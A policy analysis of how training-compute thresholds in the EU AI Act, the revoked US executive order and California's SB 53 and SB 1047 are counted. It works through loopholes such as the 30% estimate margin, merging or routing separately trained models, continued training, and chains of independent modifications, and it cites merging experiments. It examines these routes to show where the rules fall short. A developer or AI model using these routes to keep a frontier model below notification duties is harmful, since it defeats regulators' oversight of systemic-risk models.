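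Excluding recalculated results is easier to justify. To work out corrections to the model, the computer needs the intermediate results (called activations) from the pass that produced the prediction. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Recalculating all of them would add about two operations per parameter to the usual six, so a pre-training run that counts as 0.95T could take up to about 1.27T on the chips. The extra operations save memory without changing what the model learns. A developer that starts from chip-hours has to subtract them, whereas the 6 · P · D formula already leaves them out.

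### Numerical precision

Developers train models using 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Calculations with fewer bits are faster but less precise. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer cannot count an 8-bit operation as half an operation.

Precision affects the estimate if a developer calculates it from its hardware. Chips perform more operations per second with shorter numbers, so a developer that trained in 8 bits but used the chip's 16-bit peak speed would understate its total. In the draft, the AI Office expected providers to average the peak speed over the number formats they had used. The final version mentions averaging only over types of hardware, but a provider that has to count all operations equally still needs the right speed for each format.

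### Other counting rules

The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, predates the EU guidelines and contains several of the same rules. Like the guidelines, it counts operations equally at any precision, on the ground that the total number of operations is the main driver of capability, and leaves out recalculated results. It excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

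The Frontier Model Forum differs from the Commission mainly in focusing on the finished model. It treats separately trained components as one model only if the developer has also trained them together. A chatbot and the separate filter that checks its answers are therefore two models, each with its own total. The same reasoning would keep a reward model out of the main model's count. The Forum has no rule for synthetic data, which the recital explicitly includes. It also proposes that developers report only the best of the variants derived from one foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. These rules are practical, but the companies that proposed them would also have to do the reporting.

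In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the large pre-training run. Scaling laws describe pre-training, so this count has the clearest link to capability. Developers also don't have to measure a model's compute again each time they fine-tune it. When fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, including it barely changed the total.

By 2025, post-training could use a substantial share of a model's compute. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Heim and colleagues report that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute budget for post-training. They recommend "inclusionary-by-default" counting, in which developers count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. Anyone who wanted an exclusion would then have to justify it, whereas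 a rule that counts only pre-training leaves out any new technique until a regulator adds it.

Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they would probably have made different recommendations, and they expect the difficulty to continue. In self-play, for example, a model improves by competing against itself, and much of the compute goes into generating the contests rather than changing the parameters. They warn that each definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. They consider it impractical to write a specific rule for every technique, because new techniques may appear within a year.

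A broad count brings more models above the threshold, so it can make a higher threshold more attractive. Erben and colleagues recommend a broad count and would raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and a long list of models just over the threshold would make that harder.

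### Compute that the totals miss or undervalue

In an essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that compute totals are becoming a worse guide to capability because developers now use compute in so many ways. It contrasts these uses with the usual sum of pre-training and post-training compute, the method used in the revoked US executive order.

Part of the argument concerns operations that this sum leaves out. Microsoft used about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a small model, to generate synthetic data, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. At that rate, the developer in the running example would use about 0.24T for synthetic data. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models generate entire practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring instructions. Developers also use models to filter and improve existing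 data. The essay gives no compute figures for reward models, but notes that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

This criticism applies less to the EU than to the executive order. The recital mentions synthetic data, and the Commission's general rule seems broad enough to cover generated environments and filtering, though its guidelines mention neither. Reward models are a real omission. The Google DeepMind writers work for a company covered by the thresholds, but anyone can check this point against the Commission's list.

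Even if developers counted every operation, the total would give them all the same weight, although operations differ in how much capability they add. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built its reasoning model o1-high on GPT-4o, using less than 10% as much additional compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI believes performance would have barely changed if OpenAI had used the additional compute for more pre-training.

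The comparison overstates what training alone achieved, because o1-high also uses more compute to answer each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides cleaner evidence. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model. The 0.12T that the developer in the running example uses for reinforcement learning may therefore add far more capability than another 0.12T of pre-training would. A regulator could in theory give some operations more weight than others, but Epoch AI says that researchers still poorly understand how much each use of compute contributes and how the uses interact.

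### One project under several rules

The table applies the different rules to the developer's 1.25T.

| Counting rule | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | pre-training | 0.95T |
| 2023 US executive order, as described by Epoch AI | pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.07T |
| Frontier Model Forum | the same, with no rule on synthetic data | 1.07T or 1.22T |
| Erben and colleagues | all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, unless specifically excluded | at least 1.07T |
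| European Commission, if the synthetic data are private | pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.22T |
| European Commission, if the synthetic data are public | pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.07T |

The project stays below the threshold only if pre-training alone counts. If the developer cut pre-training to 0.85T, the total would be 0.97T under the executive order's method and 1.12T under the Commission's, so only the Commission's method would put the project over the threshold. Publishing the synthetic data would lower the Commission's total to 0.97T as well, without changing the model or anything that went into it.

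### The 30% margin and best judgement

With private data, the developer's total under the EU guidelines is 1.22T. If it calculated a figure below T, it would not notify the Commission. It would record the figure in the model's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request and which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, includes information on computational resources. Providers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement, so an outsider might have no document to check for a low estimate.

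The European Commission measures its 30% margin from the "reported estimate", not from the true figure. An estimate of 0.96T therefore allows for a true total of up to 0.96T × 1.3, or 1.248T, which covers the correct figure of 1.22T. The lowest estimate that would still cover 1.22T is about 0.94T. If the margin were 30% of the true figure, the developer could report as little as about 0.85T.

The draft gave providers much less room, with the AI Office presuming approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%, the figure the Frontier Model Forum had recommended. Leaving out small items worth 5% would reduce 1.22T to about 1.16T, still well above the threshold. The Commission justifies the 30% by saying that precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete.

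A developer could estimate 0.96T in good faith before the main run, by planning 0.95T of pre-training and adding 1% for fine-tuning, the usual proportion in 2024. If it later decides to use synthetic data and much more reinforcement learning, that estimate is out of date. Its duty to monitor compute continues through training, so it has to revise the figure and notify the Commission once it knows the total will exceed T.

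A developer that knows its total is 1.22T would be evading the rules if it reported 0.96T, even though that figure is within the 30% margin. The margin is for providers that cannot get a precise figure, and the guidelines also require the developer's best judgement, which is 1.22T. To justify 0.96T in its documentation, the developer would have to leave out most of the computation for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, or invent doubts about the pre-training figure. The guidelines also cannot change the Act, which bases the presumption on the amount of computation actually used.

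### The count in California

California's SB 53 has much less detail on counting. It counts integer operations (calculations with whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition does not mention synthetic data, reward models, failed experiments or a margin of error.

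With T at 10^26, the activities that SB 53 lists add up to 1.07T in the running example, so the developer is above the threshold whether or not its synthetic data count. With only 0.85T of pre-training, the listed activities come to 0.97T, and the developer is above the threshold only if generating the data was part of the training run, which the definition does not make clear. The developer would have to decide for itself, and the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, could disagree.

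## Splitting training into parts and combining the models

A developer that wants the result of a 1.5T run could train three models with 0.5T each and combine them afterwards. This works as avoidance only if the regulator does not add the three runs together and the combined model comes close to one trained in a single 1.5T run. The runs also have to produce separate models, since a developer that spreads one run over several sites or cloud accounts is still updating a single set of weights.

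### When several runs count as one model

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. It treats any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The Commission takes this broad view because techniques such as merging weights make it hard to tell one model from another.

Suppose the developer pre-trains a base model with 0.6T, makes three copies and trains each copy on different material with a further 0.3T. These copies, usually called branches, all descend from one large pre-training run, so the Commission could treat them as one model with a total of 1.5T even if the developer never recombines them. The guidelines do not discuss branches explicitly, and a provider that sold the three under different names could argue that they are three models, each with 0.9T.

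Three models trained from scratch with 0.5T each share no pre-training run, so they start out as separate models. If the developer then combines their weights, it should count the compute used to train all of them, which brings the total to 1.5T. According to the European Commission, this applies to merging and averaging weights and to building existing weights into a new model. A developer that planned the merger from the start should notify the Commission before it trains the first model. One that decided to merge later would have to notify the Commission once it knew that the merged model would exceed T.

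### What the combined models can do

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of combining models. They wanted to let hospitals, banks and other owners of confidential data contribute to a shared model without handing the data over, and did not consider compute thresholds. They trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text, then continued training separate copies on 50 billion tokens each of mathematics, code and educational text. For comparison, they trained one model on all the material together, once with the same compute as the separate copies and once with double.

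The table gives average scores on 24 tasks in eight categories.

| Model | Average score | Gain over the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 36.9 | |
| Equal average of the weights | 39.6 | 2.7 |
| Router that picks one model per query | 40.0 to 40.8 | 3.1 to 3.9 |
| Average of the models' predictions | 43.4 | 6.5 |
| Experts assembled into one model | 47.8 | 10.9 |
| Joint training, same compute | 46.3 | 9.4 |
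| Joint training, double compute | 51.5 | 14.6 |

### Averaging the weights

Branches that start as copies of one base have the same parameters in the same places, so a developer can average them position by position. This is the simplest form of model merging:

merged = base + a₁(branch₁ − base) + a₂(branch₂ − base) + a₃(branch₃ − base)

The shares a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. If they are equal, the merged model receives a third of the change that each branch made to the base. This is the main reason for diminishing returns. If the branches learned much the same thing, their average is close to any one of them, so the developer has done three times the training for about the same result. If they learned different things, averaging dilutes what each one learned. A single model trained for three times as long could have moved much further from the base.

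In Shi and colleagues' tests, equal averaging produced less than a third of the gain from joint training with the same compute. The mathematics branch alone scored 42.5, higher than its average with the other models. A weighted average reached 42.2, but it recalculated the weights for every test question, so it was not a single fixed model.

Merging has problems besides dilution. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on code, then averaged the two in different proportions. As the share of the code copy grew, the merged model's score on a coding test improved, but its score on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%. No mixture matched the first copy at mathematics and the second at code. Kim and colleagues think the two copies had drifted so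 far apart that averaging them no longer produced a good model.

Training each branch partly on the other's subject, with 70% its own material and 30% the other's, gave better results. The full method also merges the branches at the end of each round and starts the next round from the merged model. The more often a developer merges and restarts, the more the project resembles one long run with pauses, which is hard to present as several models.

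Merged models can score higher than a model trained in a single run. On a model with only 500 million parameters, Kim and colleagues report an average score of 34.1 for a plain merge, 33.4 for one model trained on mixed data, and 37.5 for their own method. They set the budget in passes over the data, so the merged branches may have used more compute in total than the single model. All of these experiments were also fine-tuning runs with about 10,000 examples per branch, a tiny amount of training compared with a run of 0.5T. Models trained from scratch would be harder to average, because networks that start from different random weights can store the same ability in different places.

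### Assembling experts into one model

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small gate sends each token to a few of them. A developer can train the experts separately and assemble them later. In the method described in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), the developer trains copies of one model on different data, uses their feedforward blocks (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time) as the experts, averages the other parameters, and then trains the assembled model further. The paper gives ordinary engineering reasons for working this way. The copies need little communication while they train, and a hardware failure stops one copy instead of the whole run.

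Shi and colleagues removed the final round of joint training. Each data owner trains its new expert, along with the matching part of the gate, next to a frozen copy of the base model's own expert. Because every new expert is trained to work with the same frozen base, the experts can also work with one another once combined. The assembled model scored 47.8, against 46.3 for joint training with the same compute, which is close to a tie with 100 test questions per subtask. Without the frozen expert during training, the score dropped to 38.8, barely better than the base, so a developer could not expect the same result from models that it had not trained for assembly.

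A second test started from a stronger base, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and compared the method with OLMo-2 7B, an open model that continued from the same checkpoint with the same additional compute. The assembled model scored 52.8 and OLMo-2 scored 49.8, but the assembled model needed 2.5 times as much compute to answer a question. The developer has to supply that extra compute for as long as the model is in use, and it does not count toward any training threshold.

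These results are the best evidence that splitting can work, but the developers split only a small part of the training. In the second test, the separate training came to 150 billion tokens on top of 4 trillion, or less than 4%.

### Keeping the models separate behind a router

A developer can also leave the three models unchanged and add a router, a program that reads each query and sends it to the model most likely to answer it well. Unlike the gate in a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses once per query and can work with models that have nothing in common. It also takes little compute to run, whereas an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, has to run all of them for every answer. *MixtureKit* (2025) describes this as a substantial computational burden.

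Shi and colleagues used small language models as routers, and the routers often chose badly. The mathematics branch scored 50.4 on the mathematics tasks, but the whole system scored only 41.5 on them with one router and 21.5 with the other. Sending each of the eight categories to the model that scored highest in it would have raised the average to about 46.4, the same as joint training with equal compute. That figure is optimistic because it relies on choosing the best model after seeing the test results, but it shows that most of the loss came from the routing.

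Erben and colleagues argue that ensembles, including routed ones, matter little for systemic risk. An ensemble typically makes better use of its members' existing abilities without creating new ones, so they conclude that an ensemble is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members has them.

Because a router takes each answer from a single model, it almost by definition cannot do better on a given query than the best of its models. It can still be good at more things than any one of them.

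That is only reassuring if a model trained with 0.5T cannot be dangerous on its own. In the first experiment, the mathematics branch improved from 8.1 to 50.4 with 5% more tokens than the base. It scored slightly higher than the joint model with the same total compute (49.4) and not much lower than the one with double (53.4). The base had trained only on general web text and had a lot to gain. Even so, if a specialist in a field such as computer intrusion could improve in the same way, the regulator would need to examine it whether or not a router combined it with other models.

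The argument is weaker for systems that combine the output of several models. When Shi and colleagues averaged the models' predictions, the ensemble scored 59.6 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, slightly above the best individual model's 57.7. On mathematics, the ensemble did far worse than the specialist model. They did not test systems in which models check or build on one another's answers, so their results don't show how much such systems could add.

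### Counting the parts

Erben and colleagues recommend different rules for different ways of combining models. For merged weights, the developer would count any shared base once and add the unique compute of every branch. For a model that starts from existing weights, including a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, the developer would count only the largest part. Each model in an ensemble or routed system would have its own total. The European Commission has a single rule, which counts the compute behind all combined or reused weights.

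The table applies these rules to the three runs of 0.5T, and to the branches of 0.3T trained from a 0.6T base.

| Counting rule | Three models from scratch | Three branches from a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| All combined weights (European Commission) | 1.5T | 1.5T |
| Shared base once, plus unique compute (Erben and colleagues, merging) | 1.5T | 1.5T |
| Largest part only (Erben and colleagues, reused weights) | 0.5T | 0.9T |
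| Router, no combined weights | 0.5T each | 0.9T each, or 1.5T if the branches are one model |

The Commission does not say whether a shared base counts once or once per branch. Adding the full totals of the three branches would give 2.7T, but the Act refers to the computation used for training, and the developer trained the base only once.

Under the largest-part rule, the project falls below the threshold in both cases. Erben and colleagues give the example of ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, combined into one mixture-of-experts model. They suggest counting 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 because such a model, like an ensemble, uses existing capabilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They warn that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They chose the rule for practicality, and at the time they saw no evidence that such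 combining would become common or that it made training more efficient. If developers did exploit the rule, they write, regulators might have to add up the compute of all the parts.

*FlexOlmo*'s results weaken the case for the largest-part rule. The assembled model did better than each of its parts in seven of the eight categories, by up to five points, and matched joint training at equal compute. Averaging weights, where Erben and colleagues would count every branch, worked much worse, so their rules would be stricter for the less effective method. The largest-part rule is also hard to reconcile with their own approach of counting compute by default.

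Even under the largest-part rule, a developer would have to split far more of its training than anyone did in these experiments. Suppose a project needs 1.5T of compute, with B for the base and p for each of three branches, so that B + 3p = 1.5T. The largest part stays within the threshold only if B + p is no more than T. Then p must be at least 0.25T and B at most 0.75T, so at least half of the training has to take place in the branches. The branches' share was under 4% in the test against OLMo-2. It was closer to 30% in the largest model that Shi and colleagues assembled, which had eight experts, but they did not compare it with a single run of the same compute.

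The Commission counts the compute used to train every part of a merged model. Erben and colleagues point out that this total rises faster than the model's capabilities, and that strict counting may discourage useful research. Some large developers, including Meta, already merge parallel branches in ordinary development. The Commission's rule will therefore sometimes cover a merged model that is less capable than its total suggests, but the provider can try to rebut the presumption. A model missed by a rule that counted only the largest part would come under the systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designated it or found that it had high-impact capabilities.

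A router falls outside all three counting rules because the developer has not combined any weights. The only obstacle in the EU guidelines is their broad notion of a model, under which branches of a shared base could count as one model. A developer could avoid that too by pre-training three unrelated models, but each would have to learn the basics separately with a third of the compute.

### Merged parts under California's law

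The definition in California's SB 53 does not mention merging, but it covers later fine-tuning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model. Merging could well be a material modification, since it changes every parameter. But merging itself takes hardly any compute, and the definition does not make clear whether the compute for a modification includes the compute used to train the other models in the merge.

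For three models trained from scratch with 0.5T each, the developer would report 1.5T if the modification includes the other two models' training and about 0.5T if it does not. The same question arises when the models are branches fine-tuned from a shared base. One branch has 0.9T, including the base's original training run, and the merged model has 1.5T only if the developer must also count the fine-tuning of the other two. The law's reference to "any" later fine-tuning favours the higher figure for branches, but a developer could argue that it had fine-tuned three separate models. The question does not arise for a router in California, because each model behind it has its own training run and its own total.

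## Continuing the training of an existing model

A developer can also spread a 1.5T run over time by training a model with 0.9T and, some months later, training the same weights with another 0.6T. Because both stages improve a single set of weights, together they can come close to one run of 1.5T, whereas averaging separately trained models loses much of what each one learned. Whether a law adds the stages together depends largely on who carries out the second one.

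### Ways to build on existing weights

In continued pre-training, the developer loads the saved weights and resumes training on broad data, much as it would after a hardware failure. Fine-tuning uses the same basic operations. It differs from pre-training only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect on the model, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). A developer that fine-tunes a model on general data with a large amount of compute is therefore continuing its pre-training, even if it calls the process fine-tuning.

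Reinforcement learning also starts from existing weights, and much of its compute goes into generating the attempts that it then scores.

Model expansion makes a model larger before training it further. Developers commonly increase data in proportion to parameters, so by the 6 · P · D formula the best model size grows with the square root of compute. In the EU, a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 90% of the threshold after 15 trillion tokens. In the same proportions, a run at 1.5 times the threshold would produce a model with about 129 billion parameters, trained on 19 trillion tokens. If a developer continues training the 100-billion-parameter model to that level without expanding it, the model ends up slightly too small for its compute. Expansion adds parameters, either derived from the existing ones or newly initialized, and the larger model learns faster than a new one because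 part of it is already trained. Many developers depart from the ideal proportions anyway, for engineering or economic reasons, so expansion is useful but not essential.

### When fine-tuning begins to matter

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer whose model was trained with less compute than the threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the existing model instead. The fine-tuning compute is also below the threshold, but the total is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a rule that would catch this disguised retraining and leave ordinary fine-tuning alone.

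To find a dividing line, they used a scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model, in which loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The paper's results vary by about 1% in loss, so they took a 2% fall as the smallest that would show with 95% certainty that a model had improved. If x is the extra compute as a share of the original, then

(1 + x)^−0.15 = 0.98

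which gives x ≈ 0.144. Pistillo and Villalobos rounded this 14.4% up to 15% to avoid false positives. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold whenever it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or in total.

There were practical reasons not to count all fine-tuning compute. Most fine-tuning used very little, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open model, too many for any regulator to follow. Fine-tuning with more than 15% of 10^26 operations would cost over $15 million, so a rule at that level would affect only large organisations.

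The 14.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from a law about pre-training, not from fine-tuning experiments. It marks the point at which an improvement in average error becomes measurable, and a dangerous ability could appear with less added compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Under their proposal, a developer with a 0.99T base could also add 14% and reach about 1.13T without having to count the addition.

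Reinforcement learning has since made a 15% cutoff harder to defend. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, at about 20%, would exceed it, although this is now an ordinary way to build a reasoning model rather than an attempt to evade regulation. OpenAI's o1-high, probably at less than 10%, would fall below it, even though its gains on hard science questions are among the largest known from post-training. Counting all later training avoids having to choose a percentage, but it requires the paperwork that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to spare small developers.

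### Savings from model expansion

Expansion reduces the total number of operations a developer needs, so it keeps its advantage even under a rule that counts every operation. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which expansion saved between 20% and 76% of training compute. One method saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium, two older language models, by starting from models half their size. Another method saved 76% on DeiT-B, an image classification model, and 39% on BERT-Base.

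A developer whose model would otherwise need 1.5T has to save more than one third of the compute to bring the total below T. A 44.7% saving would leave about 0.83T, and a 22.5% saving about 1.16T. These figures leave out the compute used to train the smaller model, which EU providers have to include. That amount can be small. In one experiment, the expanded model matched ordinary training with about half the compute, and training the small model took 1% of the total.

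BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium have at most a few hundred million parameters, and it is uncertain whether the savings would hold for a model hundreds of times larger. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the available experiments were not designed to measure equivalent compute. A developer would have good reason to save half its compute even if no law had a threshold, so most expansion is probably done for efficiency.

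One proposal would lower the threshold for expanded models to half its normal level, T, or to a fifth if the regulator wanted to allow for the largest savings. With the threshold at 0.5T, a developer whose expansion saved only 20% of the training compute would cross it with a model equivalent to an ordinary run of about 0.63T. The adjustment would therefore catch some fairly weak models, and the regulator would have to decide how much expansion triggers it.

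### One model throughout its lifecycle

In the EU, a developer that continues training its own model has to add up all the training compute, because the model's lifecycle includes all the provider's later development, even after release. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which the European Commission describes as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow. The Commission had already said in earlier questions and answers that different stages of development are not different models.

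The developer in the running example therefore has one model with 1.5T. Arguing that the second stage was a new pre-training run, and so produced a new model, would not change this, because the compute behind reused weights also counts. Starting a new run from old weights is one of the Commission's examples. The same rule covers expansion, where the small model's weights become part of the large one. Distillation, which trains a successor on the old model's outputs instead of reusing its weights, falls under a different rule.

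The Act's wording leaves some room to argue that compute used after release does not count. Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could release its model at 0.95T, train it further, and claim that the later compute came after deployment. The argument is weak, because the provider carries out the later training before it deploys the updated version, and Article 51 refers to the computation used for training without any such limit. The duty to keep monitoring compute for the rest of the model's life would also make little sense if compute stopped counting at release. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

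The developer must estimate compute before the second stage as well as the first. If it planned only 0.9T, it had nothing to notify at the start. Once it decides to add 0.6T, it knows the model will exceed the threshold and has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. It cannot wait until the total passes T, 0.1T into the new training. If it intended both stages from the beginning, it should have notified the Commission before the first. The Commission expects providers to notify when they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to meet the threshold, so budgets and chip reservations could show whether the developer should have notified then.

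A cumulative count also covers some models that nobody meant to regulate. A provider that trains a model with 0.6T and updates it with 0.1T every quarter passes T with the fifth update. By then the model may be well behind the most advanced ones, but the provider would still have to notify the Commission and try to rebut the presumption.

### When another company continues the training

The lifecycle rule does not cover modifications by an independent company. Open-weight models make such modifications easy, since anyone can download the weights and train them further. Recital 97 of the Act says that general-purpose models may be modified or fine-tuned into new models, but the Act does not specify when this happens or who is then responsible. The same gap appears in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing on the guidelines by the law firm Orrick.

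The European Commission regards an independent modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative measure because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. Under the 6 · P · D formula, if the number of parameters stays the same, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens. For the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion additional tokens.

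The Commission cites no experiments to support the one-third threshold. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a third more compute lowers loss by about 4%, roughly twice the change they considered detectable. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as forward-looking. It expects more modifiers to become providers as modifications use more compute.

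The consequences of passing the line depend on the base model. If the base has no systemic risk, the modifier takes on the ordinary provider duties only for what it changed, and documents its modification and the data it used. If the total including the base also exceeds T, the threshold applies as it would to any other provider. If the base already counts as a model with systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

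A modifier of a very large model can add a great deal of training without crossing the one-third line and becoming its provider. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the line is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold. The Commission says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks from modifications above the line, which suggests that the Commission expects it to foresee the risks from smaller ones. That division of labour is workable if the original provider has to assess systemic risks, but the provider of a base model just below the threshold does not have to.

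### A 0.9T base with 0.29T added

Suppose one company releases a 0.9T model and an unrelated company trains it with a further 0.29T. The total is 1.19T, but neither company notifies the Commission. The first company's own total remains 0.9T, and the second company's addition is only 32% of the base, so that company is not a provider under the one-third criterion. At the $2 hourly rental price used earlier, the addition would cost about $3.3 million.

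This case and the chain of additions below are hypothetical, worked out from the guidelines. Several parts of the Commission's text could close the gap:

- The second company must be independent. If it works on the first company's behalf, its 0.29T belongs to the original model's lifecycle and the first company has to notify the Commission. The Commission judges this case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. Fine-tuning through the first company's own online service could count as the first company's modification.
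- The second company must know the base's compute or be able to estimate it. If it cannot, and the base has no systemic risk, the line drops to a third of 10^23 FLOP. The addition of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP is about 87 times that amount, so the second company becomes a provider, and the total of 1.19T puts it above the threshold.
- All 0.9T must count in the comparison. The base has no systemic risk, so the Commission's narrower count applies, which is limited to compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. If 0.1T of the base went into generating synthetic data, a third of the remaining 0.8T is about 0.27T, and the addition exceeds it.
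- The change must not be significant by some other measure, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

Under the second condition, others can use the gap only if the base developer publishes its compute figure. The present fallback should not make avoidance easier for everyone who builds on the models of developers that publish the most about their training, but it does.

How much the last condition helps is uncertain. Using 0.29T for reinforcement learning might improve the base model far more than another 0.29T of pre-training would, and the European Commission could reasonably call that a significant change. But the Commission says in its general FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company that stayed below a third could rely on that sentence. A modifier might also be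 able to use well over 0.3T and still count less than that, because the narrow definition of training compute does not make clear whether the operations that generate a model's attempts in reinforcement learning contribute directly to parameter updates.

One modification of this kind would leave the developer in the running example short of 1.5T, because a base just under T plus a modification just under a third of T comes to less than 1.34T. The developer would also need an independent company with its own reasons to do the work, since a company it paid would be acting on its behalf.

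### Five additions of 30%

Successive modifications can take a model's total compute past the threshold T. If five companies in turn each add 30% of the compute behind the version they received, a model that starts at 0.3T ends at 0.3T × 1.3^5, or 1.11T.

| Addition | Compute added | New total | Share of the previous version | Share of the 0.3T base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09T | 0.39T | 30% | 30% |
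| Second | 0.12T | 0.51T | 30% | 39% |
| Third | 0.15T | 0.66T | 30% | 51% |
| Fourth | 0.20T | 0.86T | 30% | 66% |
| Fifth | 0.26T | 1.11T | 30% | 86% |

The outcome depends on what counts as the "original model". If each company compares its addition with the version it received, none of them becomes a provider. If they all compare with the 0.3T base, the second company and every company after it exceed the one-third threshold. The European Commission does not discuss such chains. Comparing with the base fits its approach better, because a modification below one third does not create a new provider, which leaves the base as the only model in the chain with a provider. But a company that downloads the fourth version may see that version as the original, and may not know its history.

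A company that made all five additions itself would have a weaker case. The Commission does not say that successive modifications by the same company count together, but five steps in a single plan look like one modification of 0.81T, nearly three times the base. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% proposal explicitly covers modifications made in instalments, and the Commission could do the same by adding one sentence.

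Five companies that coordinated their work would probably not count as independent either. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case. The chain would therefore probably not work as a deliberate way to avoid the rules. It could still arise by accident if companies build on one another's open models, and the result could be a model above 10^25 FLOP that nobody has notified to the Commission.

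### Old models and the August 2027 deadline

Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission says this extra time covers their entire lifecycle. An older model that is updated is still the same model, so the update seems to get the extra time too.

Suppose the developer released its 0.9T model in June 2025 and added 0.6T in 2026. On a literal reading, the 1.5T version is the June 2025 model at a later stage, so the developer has until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that trained a 1.5T model from scratch in 2026 would have had to notify the Commission before starting. An independent company that added 0.6T to the same 0.9T model would also be worse off than the developer, because it would become the provider of a new model. A diagram in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) shows a modification above one third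 turning a "legacy" Model A into a separate Model B.

The Act treats high-risk AI systems already on the market, such as those used in recruitment or border control, more strictly than existing general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rules apply to these systems if their operators significantly modify them. The FAQ gives no such condition for general-purpose models, only the 2027 date. That difference supports the provider's reading, since the legislators evidently could have written a similar condition for those models.

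The Commission could still treat a large continuation on broad data as a new foundational run, which would start a new lifecycle after August 2025 and end the extra time. The compute used to train the old weights would still count, so the new model would have 1.5T and the provider would have to notify the Commission. The Commission's own statement that "any subsequent development" by the provider belongs to the old model is an obstacle to this approach. A court might also decide that the extra time was meant only for models as they stood in August 2025, to let providers catch up on documentation.

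A provider can extend the benefit to a more capable model by updating an old one, but it still has to comply by 2 August 2027, however often it trains the model. It would also have to keep using weights from before August 2025, which becomes less attractive as better architectures appear. The route is most useful to a provider that has a strong old model and can improve it substantially through reinforcement learning alone.

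### The American wording

The 2023 executive order covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and did not mention fine-tuning. Epoch AI reads it as including post-training, but Pistillo and Villalobos thought it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The order left the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, which could have settled the question, but President Trump revoked the order first.

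The fine-tuning clause in California's SB 1047 left a large gap. It applied only if the starting model was already covered and the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a smaller model would apparently not have counted, however much compute the developer used. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 0.9T and fine-tuned it with another 0.9T without crossing the threshold. The state could have argued that the model, with 1.8T of total compute, was "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer called the second stage.

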